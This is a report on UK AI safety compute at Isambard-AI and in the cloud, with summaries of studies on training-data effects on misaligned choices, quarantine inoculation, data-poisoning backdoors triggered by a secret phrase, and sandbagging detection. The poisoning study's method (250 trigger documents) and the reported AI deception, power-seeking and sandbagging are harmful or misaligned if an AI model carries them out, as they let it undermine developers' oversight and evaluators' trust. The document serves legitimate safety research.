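AISI's clearest public account of how it uses the machine is an abstract in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026), the draft programme for a two-day meeting of users. Jason Gwartz of AISI called the machine "a critical part of our AI safety research" and listed uses from everyday coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs. The university repeated this in *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). Praise is expected from a guest and a host at a celebration, but the published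 studies support the claim about training.

### Commercial cloud and the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs much of its work on commercial cloud services, though it has not said what share. A job site's copy of AISI's *Software Engineer* (2025), an advertisement for its core technology team, is tagged with AWS and Azure, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to search their own research platform for cloud misconfigurations, settings that can leave rented systems open to attack.

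The cloud suits much of AISI's work. To test a company's closed model, the institute needs only ordinary servers to pose the tasks and record the answers, because the model runs on the company's chips. Isambard-AI's GPUs would be wasted on that and are better used for training models and running open-weight ones.

AISI also offers outside researchers cloud time through its Alignment Project. At the launch, the UK government promised grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in AWS credits. If the £5 million covers the whole programme and an H100 costs about £3 an hour, the credits would buy roughly 1.7 million GPU hours. That is about 3.5% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, which is substantial by the standards of academic safety research.

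*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, describes support packages put together case by case, with credits for "training, experimentation, and scaling". On the project's website, the institute says it can offer cloud credits and API credits, which pay for queries to companies' models, but it now gives no total for computing. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

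OpenAI, which gave the project $7.5 million, argued that alignment research needing frontier models and a lot of compute is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". Ministers made a similar argument for the AIRR in 2023, but the government's main fund for independent alignment researchers now offers them time on an American company's computers.

AISI has, however, given time on Isambard-AI to at least one outside group. Geodesic Research, a safety research group in Cambridge, used it for the work in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. The paper has an AISI co-author, so outside researchers seem to need a working relationship with the institute to benefit from its share.

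### Stories about AI

Geodesic's best-known study is Tice and colleagues' comparison of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different stories about AI. To measure how the models would behave, the researchers wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of another AI model. In each, an AI assistant must choose between two actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' aims or to the assistant's own values.

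Tice and colleagues then generated millions of documents, including fake news reports, research papers and film plots, that matched about two-thirds of the scenarios. They held back the other third to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios held back |
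|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over fully, while the bad ones had a small effect that did not carry over. Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model trained on almost no text about AI in dangerous situations has no pattern to follow.

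The differences remained after the further training that companies give their models before release to make them helpful and polite. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The good examples also lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

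After the further training, however, the model trained on the bad stories behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Stories of misbehaviour did lasting harm only in some versions of the experiment that introduced them late in training. The study's stronger finding is that good role models prevent deception and power-seeking. The popular account, which the University of Bristol repeats in its summary, is that bad role models produced this behaviour, and that is too simple.

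The study has two main weaknesses. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, but models of this size are too weak for more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Such variation matters little for the gap between 45% and 9%, but it could explain the gap between 45% and 51%.

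It is unclear how much of this work ran in Bristol. The researchers thank both the Bristol centre and a private provider, Cambridge Inference, and their ordinary model was one that the *Deep Ignorance* team had already trained on rented chips.

### A quarantine for bad behaviour

The later Geodesic study, from September 2026, used much larger models and examined training data that teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. One known remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that it is supposed to behave badly. The model then associates the bad habit with that instruction and mostly stops showing it when the instruction is absent.

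The Geodesic team tried to build in the same protection earlier in training. They invented a word for a "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave only in this mode. They then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations full of dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, while telling it that it was in quarantine, and tested it without the word.

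The approach partly worked. The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not read the documents. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. When the bad advice was written in German or in the style of Shakespeare, the model kept the language or style but dropped much of the bad advice, as intended.

But the barrier was incomplete. Risky advice rose to 51% when the researchers told the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word. Adding documents beyond 300 million tokens made the results worse. The method failed on a model of 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results on one of 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, was better at preventing risky advice and about as good against other misbehaviour.

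A negative result like this is useful to anyone considering relying on the method. The work needs a supercomputer more for its memory than for its computing time. Adjusting every weight of the 120-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes about 1.9 terabytes of memory, as much as 20 of Isambard-AI's GPUs have, and the largest model would need 92 GPUs. But at the speed Tice and colleagues achieved, training the 120-billion-parameter model on the documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, would take fewer than 400 GPU hours. A Gateway award would provide many times that amount.

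### Poisoned documents

AISI researchers led the third study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), with colleagues from Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They asked how many malicious documents an attacker would have to add to a model's training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

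The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, the secret phrase and gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase, and write normally otherwise.

A hundred documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In principle, anyone who can put a few hundred pages on the public web could carry out the attack, if a developer then collected those pages for training.

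Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, though it would be more of a nuisance than a danger. They also planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it. When they fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful questions if the prompt contained a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage. The study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a model a hundred times larger.

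This was by far the most compute-intensive of the three studies. The 72 training runs would take about 220,000 GPU hours by the standard estimate, assuming the speed Tice and colleagues achieved, and the 13-billion-parameter models would account for nearly three-quarters of that. The University of Bristol presents the study as work done on Isambard-AI. The researchers acknowledge the machine, but they ran the German experiments on Baskerville, an older public machine, and do not say that they trained the largest models on Isambard-AI. The paper came out in October 2025, about three months after the full Isambard-AI was switched on in July, so any large runs there probably took place during the pilots or soon after the launch.

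*Deep Ignorance*, on which AISI also worked, divided its computing in a similar way. The team trained its models on rented hardware, then used Isambard to attack them by retraining them to see whether they could be taught the dangerous knowledge they had never learned. The acknowledgements mention only the "Isambard compute cluster", without specifying which of the several generations of Bristol machine with that name was used.

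### Safety's share of the time

No published figure shows how much of the AIRR's computing time has gone to safety research. Such a figure, or something close to it, must exist, because the Bristol centre meters each project's time. The public has only hints, most of them from material meant to advertise the machine.

Safety research seems fairly well represented among the listed talks and projects. Three of the 18 research talks listed for the 2026 summit were in the AI security session, and two of the ten projects in the university's anniversary showcase were safety studies. However, organisers choose such lists for variety, so the lists don't show who uses the most GPUs.

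Counting published papers does not show how much safety research the machines have supported either. Papers by Isambard-AI users are easy to find because they carry a standard acknowledgement with a grant code, but the code identifies only the machine, not the project's subject or the hours it used. For example, it appears in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) and *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026), neither of which concerns AI safety. London Economics' count of 414 university projects has the same drawback.

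The known hours for individual projects are more helpful. The table lists the two safety studies whose hours can be estimated, alongside projects from the university's showcase.

| Project | GPU hours | Share of Isambard-AI's annual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Prima Mente's models for dementia research | 1,000,000 awarded | 2.1% |
| Language models for Welsh and other British languages | over 500,000 | over 1.0% |
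| Poisoned documents | about 220,000, estimated | 0.5% |
| Understanding human movement from video | 180,000 | 0.4% |
| Stories about AI, main comparison | about 60,000 | 0.1% |
| Financial forecasting | 50,000 | 0.1% |

Together, the two safety studies used about 280,000 GPU hours, equal to 0.6% of one year's capacity, though some of that work may have run elsewhere. One medical start-up received more than three times that many GPU hours.

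Safety research must have used more computing than these two studies suggest, because they leave out the quarantine study, AISI's daily work and the many trial runs that never reach a paper. In *Latent Introspection*, the reported experiments took only a fifth of the project's computing. If the same ratio held here, the two studies would have used about 1.4 million hours, or 3% of a year's capacity. AISI also keeps much of its research private, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A few per cent is a reasonable guess for safety's share of Isambard-AI, but the evidence does not rule out 10%. There is even less evidence for Dawn.

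The people in charge of the AIRR do not describe safety as a priority. In a July 2026 episode of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, *Node to Node*, the host asked why Isambard-AI had mattered so much to the government. Emma Hindley, the official responsible for the AIRR, cited faster science and the economic growth that follows. She spoke warmly about Geodesic's study of role models, but said of access to the machine, "This is not about advancing specific areas, this is about advancing science." Simon McIntosh-Smith added that health was the largest area of use.

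Hindley's description is not quite accurate, since UKRI listed priority subjects for its largest call of 2026, from fusion to medicine, and safety was not among them. Outside AISI's share, safety researchers compete with everyone else for time on a machine that McIntosh-Smith says is now always full.

### Models that AISI cannot run

The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on developers for access to the most advanced closed models, so even a much larger share of the AIRR would not change how it tests them. Its recruitment material offers staff "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute", which come from separate sources. The 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, for instance, relied on American companies to switch off the safeguards on the models used for comparison.

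Such tests are also becoming more demanding. In other work published in mid-2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the usual limit on how much computing an AI agent may use on a task. The agents could then solve harder problems, and the frontier of AI capability appeared to be advancing at a different speed. A tester who stops too early may therefore underestimate a dangerous model's abilities. But if the model is closed, the extra computing runs on the developer's chips, and AISI must pay for it or request it.

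A post on AISI's model transparency team, advertised until June 2026, combines both kinds of work. According to a copy of the advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the successful candidate would use records that several companies supply to AISI to compare how easily people can monitor the written reasoning of different frontier models. The candidate would also experiment on open-weight models and look inside them for signs of bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Public GPUs can support only the second task.

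At the Bristol summit, AISI researcher Sid Black presented a study of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One team set up the deception and another tried to detect it with ten methods. None was reliable, and the more effective ones required deep access to the model, which outside testers often do not have. AISI can develop such methods on Isambard-AI using open models, but it needs the developer's permission to use them on a closed model.

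AISI has no legal power to demand that permission, and The Star reports that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. This is a good reason to study training on a public machine. Souly, Tice and their colleagues controlled exactly what their models were trained on, so they could trace a behaviour to its cause. Nobody outside a company can do this with a commercial model. Their results still need checking at a larger scale than Isambard-AI can support. The university reports that OpenAI has begun to use Geodesic's invented documents in its own experiments.
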